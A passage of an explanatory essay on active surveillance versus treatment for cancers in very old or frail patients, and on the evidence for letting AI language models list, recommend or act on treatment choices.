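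The radiologists in MASAI kept the decision to recall a woman for tests. The program put about 1% of mammograms in its highest category. The radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

### Monitoring low-risk DCIS

Most of the in situ cancers in MASAI were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not broken out of it. Only some DCIS ever becomes invasive. Surgeons usually remove it, and patients often have radiotherapy afterward.

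The American trial COMET tested whether women with low-risk DCIS could have regular mammograms instead of the usual treatment. Shelley Hwang and colleagues randomly assigned 957 women aged 40 or over to the usual treatment or to monitoring, with surgery if the disease progressed. ESMO's *Active monitoring promising for women with low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ* (2025) reports that after two years, 5.9% of the women assigned to usual treatment and 4.2% of those assigned to monitoring had an invasive cancer in the same breast. Monitoring was therefore no worse by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

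The figure is higher for usual treatment because surgery can reveal invasive cancer that was already there, not because it causes it. A biopsy samples only part of the DCIS, so pathologists sometimes find an invasive cancer only after surgeons remove the whole area. In a monitored woman, the same cancer goes undetected until it shows on a mammogram.

LORD, a European trial, compared surgery with active surveillance for low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). According to HealthDay's *EBCC active surveillance seems safe for grade 1 to 2 DCIS*, invasive cancer later appeared in 1% of women in the surgery group and 6% of those under surveillance, and the trial's safety board advised the researchers to stop recruiting. When the researchers included cancers found at the first operation, the figure for surgery rose to 9%. The ASCO Post's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for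 low-risk DCIS* reports that the invasive cancers in the surveillance group were slightly larger, averaging 9 mm compared with 6 mm, but no more aggressive. Many of the women had chosen surveillance themselves, so LORD is weaker evidence than a fully randomised trial.

COMET has two other weaknesses. Many women did not follow their assigned plan. Only 264 of the 484 in the usual-treatment group had surgery, and 82 of the 473 in the monitoring group also had it, which makes the groups look more alike than they would have otherwise. About seven in ten of the monitored women also took hormone-blocking tablets, so most were being treated as well as monitored.

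The other weakness is that follow-up lasted only two years. DCIS can take ten years or more to become a dangerous cancer, so a healthy woman of 60 can't conclude much from the results. They are more reassuring for someone like A than for most of the women who took part, because two years may be most of the life she has left. If a mammogram had found low-risk DCIS in her, she would have little reason even to be monitored.

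### Surgery or tablets for older women

Doctors would rarely advise leaving invasive breast cancer untreated, because it can spread and kill within a few years, and before that it can break through the skin. But if its cells have oestrogen receptors, tablets that block or lower oestrogen can often shrink it or stop it growing for some years, so an older woman may be able to avoid an operation.

In *Surgery versus primary endocrine therapy for operable primary breast cancer in elderly women* (2014), Jenna Morgan and colleagues reviewed seven randomised trials in women aged 70 or over. Survival did not differ clearly between women who had surgery and those who took only tamoxifen tablets, but tumours were much more likely to start growing again on tamoxifen alone. The trials are old, and most did not test for oestrogen receptors, so tablets probably work better in the women who take them now.

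Lynda Wyld and colleagues studied more recent practice in the UK's Age Gap project and published two papers called *Bridging the age gap in breast cancer* (2021). The first followed 2,854 women with receptor-positive cancer, nearly all aged 70 or over. Of these, 2,354 had surgery as well as tablets and 500 had tablets alone. The women on tablets alone were older and frailer, and a far higher proportion of them died.

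For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched women by age, health and stage of cancer. The matched women had a median age of 81, and the death rate from all causes was still 28% lower in those who had surgery. Their death rate from breast cancer was 26% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Surgery can't prevent deaths from heart disease or dementia, so if those deaths also fell, the surgeons had probably chosen women who were healthier in ways the matching missed. The survival curves for breast cancer began to separate only after four or five years. Wyld and colleagues concluded that surgery is better for most older women but that tablets alone may be reasonable for those unlikely to live five years.

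The second paper reports a trial of a booklet and an online tool in 46 breast units and 1,339 women. The tool estimated survival with each treatment from the woman's age, her other illnesses, how well she managed daily tasks and the details of her tumour. At units that had the tool and the booklet, 21.0% of women with receptor-positive cancer had tablets alone, compared with 15.4% at the other units. Women who were offered the choice also understood it better. Quality of life and survival were similar in the two groups. The tool is simpler than a program that reads mammograms, but it is more relevant to an older woman's treatment decision because it uses information about her as well as her tumour.

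Suppose A's carers find a 2 cm lump in her breast. Leaving it alone, as with the lesion on her back, would be a poor plan because it could become a painful open wound while she is still alive. Surgery under general anaesthetic would be hard on her, and she is unlikely to live the four or five years needed for surgery to show an advantage over tablets. Taking one more tablet a day would be much easier. A needle biopsy of the lump, unlike a biopsy of the lesion on her back, could well be worth the distress, because it would show whether the tumour has the receptors that the tablets need to work.

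### The ten-year line in prostate cancer

Prostate specialists have gone furthest in setting rules based on life expectancy. *Therapeutic Alliances for Optimizing the Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer* (González-del-Alba, Martínez Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) describes active surveillance as the standard of care for most men with low-risk cancer, and observation (watchful waiting) as the recommended approach for those expected to live less than ten years.

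One reason for the line is that the benefit of a cure comes late. Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, review the main trials. SPCG-4 began before blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) were common, and most of its 695 men had cancers found without screening. After up to 29 years, 71 of the 347 men assigned to surgery had died of prostate cancer, compared with 110 of the 348 assigned to watchful waiting. Surgery clearly saved lives, but only men who lived long enough could benefit. PIVOT compared surgery with observation in 731 men in the early years of PSA testing. After up to 22 years, 68% of the surgery group and 73% of the observation group had died of any cause, a difference that could be due to chance.

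The other reason is that surveillance is itself a burden. European guidance for 2026 recommends a PSA test at least every six months and a repeat biopsy every two to three years, with no further biopsies once life expectancy falls below ten years. A prostate biopsy is unpleasant and can cause infection, so it makes little sense for a man who would not have curative treatment anyway.

The right life-expectancy limit for observation depends on the tumour as well as the man, as in the formula for time to benefit. For men with high-risk prostate cancer and no symptoms, González-del-Alba and colleagues set the limit at about five years rather than ten, presumably because these cancers do harm sooner.

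Suppose B turns out to have low-risk prostate cancer. He has about a one in four chance of living another ten years, based on the survival figures used for his BCC. His urologist would probably advise watchful waiting, without routine biopsies, while his dermatologist advises surgery for the BCC, which is far less likely to kill. Both would be right, because the BCC could damage his eyelid within a few years and takes only a morning to remove, while the prostate cancer will probably not harm him in his lifetime and treating it could leave him incontinent.

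### What ProtecT found after 15 years

ProtecT, a British trial, is the best evidence on waiting in cancers found through PSA tests. It randomly assigned 1,643 men to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. These are the results after a median of 15 years, as Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues report them:

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
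| Cancer spread to distant sites | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Any clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The differences in deaths could be due to chance. Taken at face value, they suggest that operating on 100 men at the start would have prevented about one death from prostate cancer in 15 years. Freddie Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* that about 22% of all the men in the trial died from any cause over the same period.

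But with monitoring, about five more men in every 100 had cancer that spread, which can cause bone pain and usually means years of hormone treatment. That difference might matter more to a man who dreads a painful illness than to one who cares only about how long he lives. The men were aged 50 to 69 when they joined, and about six in ten of those assigned to monitoring had surgery or radiotherapy later. ProtecT therefore shows that most men can safely delay treatment. It is weaker evidence for never treating a man of 84, although he has fewer years in which the cancer could spread.

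Modern surveillance may work better than the monitoring in ProtecT. Doctors in that trial relied mainly on PSA tests, without the MRI scans they would use now, and more than a third of the men had intermediate-risk or high-risk cancer. In Canary PASS, an American study of 2,155 men on a planned schedule of tests and biopsies, an estimated 0.1% had died of prostate cancer after ten years, though 49% had been treated by then. Results in ordinary practice look worse. Among 21,282 men with low-grade cancer in Ontario, those on surveillance died of prostate cancer at a 66% higher rate than those treated immediately. However, the absolute difference in survival was only about one percentage point, and the men were not randomised.

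Treatment can do lasting harm. Surgery can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction, and radiotherapy can damage the bladder and bowel, as Zattoni, Mari and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Active Surveillance for Low-Risk Prostate Cancer*. Surgeons have responded to the evidence. In 2010, 32.4% of prostates removed in a large US registry contained only the lowest grade of cancer, and by 2020 the figure was 7.8%. But Zattoni and colleagues point out that the registry can't reveal overtreatment that results from ignoring a man's other illnesses or life expectancy. No comparable change is visible for BCC, and doctors in Linos's studies treated people near the end of life much like everyone else.

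A good rule doesn't ensure good follow-up either. Among older American men whose doctors at first left the cancer untreated, insurance claims showed that only 39% began a recognisable surveillance programme within a year. Some of the others may have been on watchful waiting by choice, but the claims can't distinguish them from men who had been forgotten. A skin clinic's note that contains only "watch and wait" has the same problem.

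### Software that grades prostate biopsies

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the glands look under a microscope, from grade group 1, the least aggressive, to 5. Surveillance depends heavily on this grade, and pathologists often disagree about it.

Peter Ström, Kimmo Kartasalo and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and grading of prostate cancer in biopsies*, 2020) trained a program to do the same job, using more than 6,600 digitised biopsy samples from 976 Swedish men, and tested it on samples from other men. It was almost perfect at separating samples with cancer from those without. For grading, they compared it with 23 specialist pathologists on the same 87 samples. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's average agreement with the specialists was 0.62, and the specialists' own averages ranged from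 0.60 to 0.73.

The program had therefore learned to grade about as well as an expert, at the lower end of the range. That could help a hospital with no specialist pathologist. Software also has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same image every time, but this consistency can do harm. If a program tends to put borderline samples in grade group 2 instead of 1, every hospital that uses it will move some men from surveillance towards treatment.

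A grade informs one part of the choice, how likely the cancer is to spread if untreated. It comes only from the tissue that the needle reached, so the program can't detect a worse tumour a centimetre away. It also has no bearing on whether B will live ten years or how much he would mind being incontinent. If his cancer were in grade group 1 or 2, the advice would probably be the same, and a second opinion from software would add little. If it were in group 5, he might need treatment soon even at 84, and checking the grade would be well worthwhile.

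### Small thyroid cancers

Papillary thyroid cancer is the most common thyroid cancer, and small papillary tumours are rarely fatal. *Long-Term Durability of Active Surveillance of Small, Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Sawka, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Toronto study in which 200 patients could choose surgery or surveillance. Their tumours were under 2 cm and had not visibly spread. The 155 who chose surveillance had an ultrasound scan, blood tests and an examination every six months for two years, then once a year.

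After five years, 94.9% of those aged 65 or over were still under surveillance, compared with 79.1% of those aged 45 to 64 and 58.5% of those under 45. It would be easy to conclude that thyroid cancers grow more slowly in old people. That may be true, and earlier studies suggest it, but it explains only part of this result:

| Reason for leaving surveillance | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
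| The cancer progressed | 8 of 40 | 10 of 75 | 3 of 40 |
| The patient preferred treatment | 9 of 40 | 6 of 75 | 0 of 40 |

Chance could explain the differences in progression, but probably not the differences in preference. Younger patients often changed their minds about living with a cancer, but none of the older ones did. This fits the interviews about skin cancer, in which age was the only theme that always counted in favour of waiting.

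Nobody in the study died of thyroid cancer or had it spread to distant organs during a median follow-up of almost six years, and patients who had surgery later did about as well as those who had it at once. But only 40 older patients were under surveillance, and all of them had chosen it. The true share who leave surveillance within five years could be as low as 1% or as high as 15%.

In thyroid cancer, as in skin cancer, the tumour's position matters. *Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma in the Era of De-Escalation* (Gomez-Ramirez, Arranz Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) describes older patients with a single tumour well inside the gland as ideal candidates for surveillance. It advises against surveillance if the tumour is close to the windpipe or the nerve that works the voice box, where a few millimetres of growth could do real damage. Surgery can also damage that nerve, upset the body's control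 of calcium, or leave the patient needing thyroid tablets for life.

The term "ideal candidate" could mislead a doctor whose patient is very frail. Patient B could have yearly scans, because he is fit enough for an operation if the tumour grows. If a hospital scan for something else found a small thyroid cancer in Patient A, watchful waiting would suit her better, with treatment if she had trouble swallowing or breathing.

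### How the choices compare

The table sets these cancers beside BCC. The times to benefit are rough, and assume that the cancer causes no symptoms at present.

| Cancer | Risk of death if untreated | Time to benefit from treatment | Burden of treatment | What AI contributes | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCC | Close to zero | Months near the eye, often years elsewhere | Usually a short procedure | Flags the lesion | Whether it will bother this patient |
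| Low-risk DCIS | Low for some years, then uncertain | Probably ten years or more | Breast surgery, often radiotherapy | Flags the mammogram | Whether she will live long enough for it to matter |
| Invasive, receptor-positive breast cancer | High over several years | Four to five years for surgery over tablets | An anaesthetic and an operation | Flags the mammogram | Whether she is fit for surgery and wants it |
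| Low-risk prostate cancer | About 3% in 15 years in ProtecT, with later treatment for many | Ten years or more | Possible incontinence, impotence or bowel damage | Grades the biopsy | His life expectancy, and how he weighs side effects against spread |
| Small papillary thyroid cancer | None in six years in Toronto | Unknown, probably many years | Risk to the voice, possibly tablets for life | Can score how suspicious a lump looks on ultrasound | Whether its position is safe and the patient can live with it |

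In every row, AI helps find or describe the cancer. The decisions in the last column depend on the patient, and most would still need a doctor even if the software never made a mistake.

Doctors can recommend waiting most firmly in prostate cancer, where ProtecT followed randomised groups for 15 years. COMET supports monitoring low-risk DCIS, but its results so far cover only two years. In thyroid cancer, the evidence comes from studies like the one in Toronto, in which patients chose between surveillance and immediate surgery. No randomised trial appears to have compared the two. The evidence for waiting in BCC will be similarly limited until the Michigan trial's results are available.

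Even the randomised trials mostly left out people as old as A and B. ProtecT enrolled nobody over 69, and half the women in COMET were under about 64. The exceptions are the old tamoxifen trials, which enrolled only women aged 70 or over. They tested a gentler treatment, rather than waiting, in people who might not live to need a stronger one. Nobody has yet run a similar trial for skin cancer in people of that age.

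## Whether AI should recommend the treatment

Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write a plausible treatment plan from a short description of a cancer patient. Most studies test these plans by comparing them with doctors' decisions, which shows little about whether patients would be better off. So far the evidence supports using such software to list a patient's treatment options, but not to choose between them.

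### From case summary to treatment plan

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then train it further to give useful answers. To get a treatment recommendation, a doctor types in a case summary and an instruction. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (2026), Babic, Umihanic and colleagues did this for 151 people with newly diagnosed melanoma at a hospital in Bosnia and Herzegovina. For each patient, they uploaded the guidelines from the year of diagnosis, told the model to act as a tumour board (a group of specialists who meet to recommend a patient's treatment) and pasted in the case.

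Their published example is a 76-year-old woman. The summary includes more than a dozen details of her melanoma and her operations, and notes that she has high blood pressure and is fully active. It doesn't include who lives with her or what she wants. A model can't use this information unless someone adds it or the software prompts for it.

In an agent system, the model can take several steps before it answers, such as searching for research papers. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (De Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a main model splits the case into topics such as surgery and radiotherapy. It passes each topic to another copy of the model, which can search the web and a database of medical papers. The main model then combines the answers into one plan, and another copy checks the plan's claims. In the most elaborate version,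 the main model also chooses which copies to create.

The extra steps didn't reliably improve the AI's treatment plans. De Almeida and colleagues tested seven set-ups using the cases of 72 real patients from a private clinic in Brazil, and scored each plan against a checklist based partly on what the patient's own doctors had done. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score, 0.594 out of 1, in the most elaborate set-up. Access to web searches and medical papers improved some models' plans and made others worse. An oncologist found 75 errors in ten plans by Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the better performers, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations, 12 missing ones and 17 correct ones with the wrong reasons. Gemini 3.5 Flash had also written the checklists, so some of its own mistakes may have counted as correct answers.

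### Agreeing with doctors and being right

In the melanoma study, four oncologists rated how closely each model's plan agreed with the hospital's tumour board, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). ChatGPT-5 Thinking averaged 3.30, ChatGPT-4o 3.26, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.13 and DeepSeek-V3.2 3.04. About 6% of the ratings for the two ChatGPT models were 1 or 2, compared with about 20% for the other two.

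These are good scores, but many of the cases were easy. The board had recommended surgery alone for 68% of the patients, and 46% had only one realistic option. Agreement can be much lower in harder cases. Babic and colleagues cite a study of sarcoma, a group of rare cancers, in which models matched the most common tumour board recommendation in only 20% to 60% of cases.

They also state that agreement with a tumour board is not evidence that patients do better. If doctors tend to make a particular mistake, software that makes it too will score higher on agreement. Suppose 100 very frail patients each have a small BCC, and doctors treat 97 of them, roughly the share in Linos's first study. Suppose treatment is the better choice for only 60, and the doctors were right to leave the other three untreated. A program that recommends treatment for everyone agrees with the doctors 97 times but is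 right only 60 times. A perfect program recommends treatment for the right 60 and waiting for the other 40. It agrees with the doctors only 63 times, so it would look much worse in a study of agreement.

Comparing software with guidelines has a similar weakness. Guidelines for BCC still favour treatment, so a program that follows them closely would tend to recommend removing A's lesion.

### What happened to patients when doctors and software agreed

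In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also looked at how long patients lived. They took the records of 13,614 people in a Korean registry who were diagnosed with the most common type of liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 these records and the guidelines of the time, and asked for the single best treatment for each patient. Doctors had treated these patients years earlier, so the answers did not affect anyone's care.

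ChatGPT's choice matched the treatment the patient had received in 31.1% of cases, Gemini's in 32.7% and Claude's in 26.8%. The table compares death rates between patients whose treatment matched the model's choice and other patients at the same stage, after adjusting for some of the differences between them.

| Stage of cancer | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 26% lower | 10% lower | 15% lower |
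| Intermediate | 1% higher | 15% higher | 6% higher |
| Advanced | 65% higher | 59% higher | 48% higher |

This pattern could arise even if the software's advice had no value, so it doesn't show that doctors should follow the software in early liver cancer and ignore it in advanced cancer. Suppose the software recommends surgery for 100 people with early cancer. Doctors operate on the 60 whose livers work well and give the 40 with weak livers a gentler treatment. The 60 whose treatment matched the software's advice live longer, largely because they were healthier to begin with, and surgery might have killed some of the other 40.

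The records fit this explanation. In early cancer, patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's choice were older and had weaker livers. In advanced cancer, the software mostly recommended drugs or comfort care, while doctors often treated the tumour directly in patients whose livers still worked well, and those patients counted as mismatches. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 24% of the mismatched patients, compared with 62% of those whose treatment matched. The pattern remained after Yang and colleagues tried several statistical corrections, but no correction can account for facts missing from the registry. They treat the survival results as associations only.

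The study is more informative about which factors influenced the doctors' and models' choices. The researchers built decision trees, which are series of simple splits such as "is the tumour larger than 5 cm?", to reproduce those choices. The stage of the cancer mattered most for both. After that, the doctors' choices depended more on the patient's condition, especially platelet count and blood clotting, which both reflect how well the liver works. The models' choices depended more on the cancer itself, especially the size and number of tumours and whether they had grown into a major vein.

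That difference would matter a great deal for A. Among the people with early liver cancer who had received only supportive care, ChatGPT recommended surgery for 107, destroying the tumour with heat for 82 and a liver transplant for 45. Some of these 234 people may have been undertreated, but others may have been too ill for the treatment or have refused it. The registry recorded only the treatment each patient received, not the alternatives the doctor offered, so a patient's refusal looks the same as a doctor's decision not to offer treatment.

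### Guideline questions and individual cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine newer models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, on 2,005 cancer decisions. Of these, 1,586 came from US guidelines. The other 419 came from published reports of people with colorectal cancer, and for these the answer counted as correct was the treatment the patient's doctors had given.

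Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline questions, with 37.2% correct, and GLM-5.1 did best on the individual cases, with 33.8%. For 36% of the guideline questions and 66% of the cases, none of the nine models answered correctly. A hospital that ran all nine and compared their answers would still have no correct answer to choose from for 42% of the decisions.

The models were better at choosing between treatments than at identifying when a patient needed a different kind of care. At least one model was right 78% of the time when the question was which of several treatments in one part of a guideline suited the patient, but only 23% of the time when the patient's situation called for moving to a different part of the guideline. A's case is more like the second situation. A model could compare excision, scraping and cream for her competently without addressing whether she should have any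 of them.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. The marking was strict, and on more than half of the decisions that no model got right, all nine received partial credit, though usually very little. The individual cases are also a poor test of advice, because doctors tend to publish reports about unusual patients and treatments, and another specialist might well have chosen differently. The guideline results are more reliable. Two oncologists checked 80 of the decisions that no model got right, nearly all from guidelines, and both judged the official answer wrong in only two. But the researchers didn't give the questions to doctors, so we don't know how much better a doctor would have done.

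### Software that answers before it has the facts

For 348 of the guideline questions, the right response was to ask for a missing fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this correctly most often, on 24.1% of them, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model committed to an action when it should have stopped, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so on about 21% of the guideline questions, and the other seven models did so on 4% to 8%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were no more accurate overall than the other models.

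*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases invented by a blood cancer specialist. Each model worked through every case in three stages. At every turn, it could either request one piece of information, such as a scan or a blood test, or give its diagnosis and treatment plan.

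The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. In the first two stages, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last stage, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available, they obtained only 26%, often stopping after one or two requests. Models that obtained more information scored higher, but that doesn't prove that requesting more would have raised a particular model's score, since a better model may both request more and reason better.

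The models' explanations were often clear and well organised even when their conclusions were wrong. A busy doctor might reasonably take a clear explanation as a sign that the conclusion is right.

Newer models did better in this test, so the problem may shrink. But the missing information in these cases was mostly laboratory and genetic results, which anyone trained in medicine knows to look for. In A's case, the missing information would include how she reacts when someone changes a dressing, and a model would have to identify this as relevant to whether to remove a skin cancer.

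### Tests with old or frail patients

None of these studies was designed around very old patients. In the Korean registry, the average age was 63, and only 2.7% of patients spent most or all of the day in a bed or chair, as A does (the two worst levels of performance status). In the melanoma study, 93% of patients were fully active or nearly so. One of the questions that all nine of Zhang and colleagues' models got completely wrong came from a guideline on cancer in older adults, but a single question is weak evidence.

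In a more relevant study, cited by Babic and colleagues, Birsin and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a tumour board's for 179 people with colon cancer that had not spread. The two agreed about 70% of the time, but less often when the patient was elderly and frail with several risk factors. The lower agreement doesn't show which was right, because the board could have been too cautious or the software's recommendations too aggressive. But it suggests that results from fitter patients may not apply to someone like A.

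Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to A's problem in *OpenMTB-Audit*, using 500 invented lung cancer cases. They gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it a proposed treatment and asked whether the treatment was supported, partially supported or unsupported, or whether there was too little information to tell. "Partially supported" meant that the drug suited the tumour but a doctor should reconsider it because, for example, the patient was very unfit or had already had many treatments.

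This was the right label in 60 cases. Across eight set-ups, the models failed to give it in 83% to 100% of those cases, although the instructions had explained it. In one set-up, GPT-4o called 31 of the 60 treatments supported, which could lead to overtreatment, and the other 29 unsupported, which could lead to undertreatment. A simple program that followed fixed rules got 56 of the 60 right. The same team wrote the rules and the cases, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems, but it suggests that a rule such as "if the patient spends most of the day in a chair, ask a doctor" could make a language model safer.

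GPT-4o is an old model, and research on this subject goes out of date quickly. Yang and colleagues published their results in January 2026 but ran the models in March 2025. The most recent models in these studies include GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have since released newer models, which may well do better.

### The case for leaving the choice to doctors

Weak test results are a reason not to rely on today's software. Four claims support keeping the choice with doctors even if the software improves: the medical record leaves out facts that matter, the choice depends on the patient's values, someone has to be accountable for it, and an operation can't be undone.

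A referral can leave out facts that a doctor would notice in person. The referral for A might give her age, the size of the lesion and the software's label. A doctor who visits her can also learn that she is frightened of strangers and that the lump is soft and doesn't hurt when he presses it.

But software can ask questions too. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (Spiess, Zitu and colleagues, 2026) describes OncoBrain, a program that asks the clinician about missing details before it writes a plan. If a program asked A's carers the right questions, it could easily have more information about her than a surgeon who had read only the referral letter. Somebody would still have to feel the lump and notice what the carers didn't think to mention, but a nurse could do much of that. So this claim supports having a person examine A and talk to the people who know her. It gives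 no strong reason why a doctor must then make the choice, and the claim will get weaker as software gets better at asking questions.

B's choice depends partly on how much more he would mind a larger operation later than a smaller one now. No guideline or photograph contains that information, so a model's recommendation of one best treatment has to rest on an assumption about his preference, usually an unstated one.

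Doctors make such assumptions too. A surgeon may dislike leaving any cancer untreated, and a tired surgeon may not ask B what he thinks. Software could put the question to every patient in the same words, and might follow B's answer more reliably than some doctors would. This is a serious objection, and it shows that the choice belongs to B rather than to his doctor. But B needs the doctor's help to make it. He may not know how he feels about a larger operation until someone has described one, and his first answer may rest on a misunderstanding that a doctor would notice.

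If one surgeon is too keen to operate, B can ask another, but if hundreds of hospitals use a program with the same tendency, a second opinion may come from the same software. A can't answer the question. A preference predictor could provide a guess about what she would have wanted, but somebody would still have to weigh that guess against how she behaves now.

Someone has to answer for the treatment decision. If A's lesion is left untreated and starts to bleed, her daughter will want to know why it wasn't treated, and someone will have to reconsider the plan.

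A company could be made to pay when its software gives bad advice, and it may have more money than a doctor and more power to prevent the same mistake elsewhere. But besides compensation, A's daughter needs someone who knew the reasons for the decision at the time, can explain them and can change it that afternoon. The company can answer for whether its program works as advertised, but it never agreed with her that a trip to hospital would do her mother more harm than good. Even if the software made better choices than doctors, she would still need a person with the authority to decide, who for cancer treatment is normally a doctor.

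**An operation can't be undone.** A surgeon can't put back skin removed from beside B's eye, whereas a wrong label on a photograph can be corrected later.

This is a good reason for caution, but leaving the choice to doctors doesn't guarantee caution. In Linos's studies, doctors treated people near the end of life much as they treated everyone else. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as it did to the man with the tumour on his ear. Software might prevent some unnecessary operations. For example, before a hospital confirmed surgery for A, a program could flag that her records mention advanced dementia and that nobody has written down why she would benefit.

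A mistaken warning of this kind would waste a few minutes, while a mistaken operation could leave A in pain for weeks. It therefore makes sense to let software flag a decision to operate for review long before letting it make one. It should also flag decisions to wait, or it would push doctors towards undertreatment. If B's doctor wrote "too old for surgery", the program could prompt the doctor to check whether anyone had assessed B's frailty.

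Together, these claims justify leaving the choice to the patient and a doctor, but not leaving doctors to choose as they do now. The missing facts matter less as software improves, but someone will still need to discuss the patient's values and answer for the decision. Both require the doctor to spend time with the patient. A doctor who signs for A's operation without learning anything about her meets neither need.

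### Listing options, recommending one and acting

In a treatment decision, software can list the options, recommend one, or act on its own choice, for example by booking an operation. Each of these gives the software more influence than the one before and calls for stronger evidence.

| Role | What it could mean for A | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| List options | Describes leaving the lesion alone, scraping, freezing, excision and creams, with the burden of each | The lists are accurate and complete for very old and frail patients |
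| Recommend one | Advises leaving it alone and gives reasons | Patients do better when their doctors have the advice |
| Act | Closes the referral, or books surgery | All of the above, and a very low rate of serious mistakes without a doctor's check |

Researchers could test fairly quickly how well AI lists treatment options. They could write 200 cases of old people with skin cancers, ask specialists and patients which options each list should include, and count how often the software left one out. Omissions are especially important to check because they were the main weakness of the lower-scoring plans in the melanoma study. For people like A, the most important test would be whether the list included "leave it alone" and described it fairly.

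OncoBrain's developers want the software to play a similar role, proposing a small set of plans with different balances of benefit and side effects, from which the clinician chooses. In their study, three groups of clinicians gave its plans average scores of 4.6 to 4.7 out of 5 for agreement with evidence and guidelines. But almost all the cases were invented, and some of the authors work for the company behind the program. Clinicians' approval is also not enough to show that the plans would help patients.

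A list of options can also amount to a recommendation, for example if it gives waiting a cure rate of 0%. Researchers should therefore check whether changing its order or wording changes what people choose.

Agreement with tumour boards, however close, would not be enough to justify letting AI recommend a treatment. The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned clinics to receive the software's recommendations or not, then followed patients for long enough to record bleeding, larger operations, complications and regret. In skin cancer that means several years, because much of the benefit of treatment comes late. The trial would need to include people in their late eighties and nineties, and care home residents who can't consent for themselves, with proper safeguards.

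Trials like this are possible. The Age Gap project ran one to test its decision tool for older women with breast cancer, and the tool didn't clearly improve survival or quality of life. A language model might do better, but its developers should have to show that it does.

A trial should also measure how much work the recommendations create. The oncologist who checked every claim in the ten breast cancer plans for de Almeida and colleagues took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per plan. Checking advice about one small BCC would take far less time, but if doctors have no time to check a recommendation properly, some will accept it because it came from a computer, and others will ignore it. The trial should therefore take place in ordinary clinics with ordinary workloads.

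If software acts without a doctor checking its decision, its rate of serious mistakes has to be very low. Software that makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 100. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake. Enough of these cases would have to come from very frail people, because results from healthy 60-year-olds would reveal little about the software's mistakes in frail patients. Models that acted too early on 4% to 21% of guideline questions are a long way from this standard.

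The software would also have to detect cases it could not handle reliably and pass them to a doctor. Zhang and colleagues suggest building a separate program to predict which questions a model is likely to get wrong. That seems sensible, but a hospital would need to test this program as carefully as the model, because no doctor would review a case that the program wrongly classed as easy.

The more harm an action could do, the more evidence we should require before letting software take it. Software could already ask A's care home for a new photograph every three months, because the worst likely result is an unnecessary photograph. It could also bring forward a doctor's visit if the staff reported bleeding. Closing A's referral is riskier, because the lesion might be an SCC and nobody would be watching it. Booking surgery is risky too, because A's daughter might not feel able to cancel it.

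## How a doctor's review can become a formality

Experiments in several kinds of diagnosis have found that doctors who check an AI result often accept it when it is wrong. Experienced doctors make this mistake less often, but experience does not reliably prevent it. There is much less evidence about treatment decisions, though a flag could plausibly lead to an operation that nobody deliberately chose.

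### How a review can exist only on paper

Suppose a dermatologist has three hours to review 60 cases from photographs, including A's. The software has labelled her lesion as melanoma. He thinks it looks more like a BCC, but he isn't certain and has only three minutes to decide. The referral doesn't mention that A hits out when anyone changes a dressing. He clicks "biopsy". The hospital's records will show that a doctor reviewed the case, although his review added almost nothing to the software's label.

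More time might have helped him study the picture, but he would still have had to ring the care home to learn how A reacts to a dressing. He may also be out of practice at disagreeing with the software, or afraid of blame. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, or for ignoring advice that was correct.

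In A's case those risks are probably unequal. If the dermatologist overrules the flag and the lesion is a melanoma, the warning he rejected will be on record, but probably nobody will complain if he orders an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors might naturally order more tests to protect themselves, though Sánchez treats this as an untested hypothesis.

### Wrong advice in mammography

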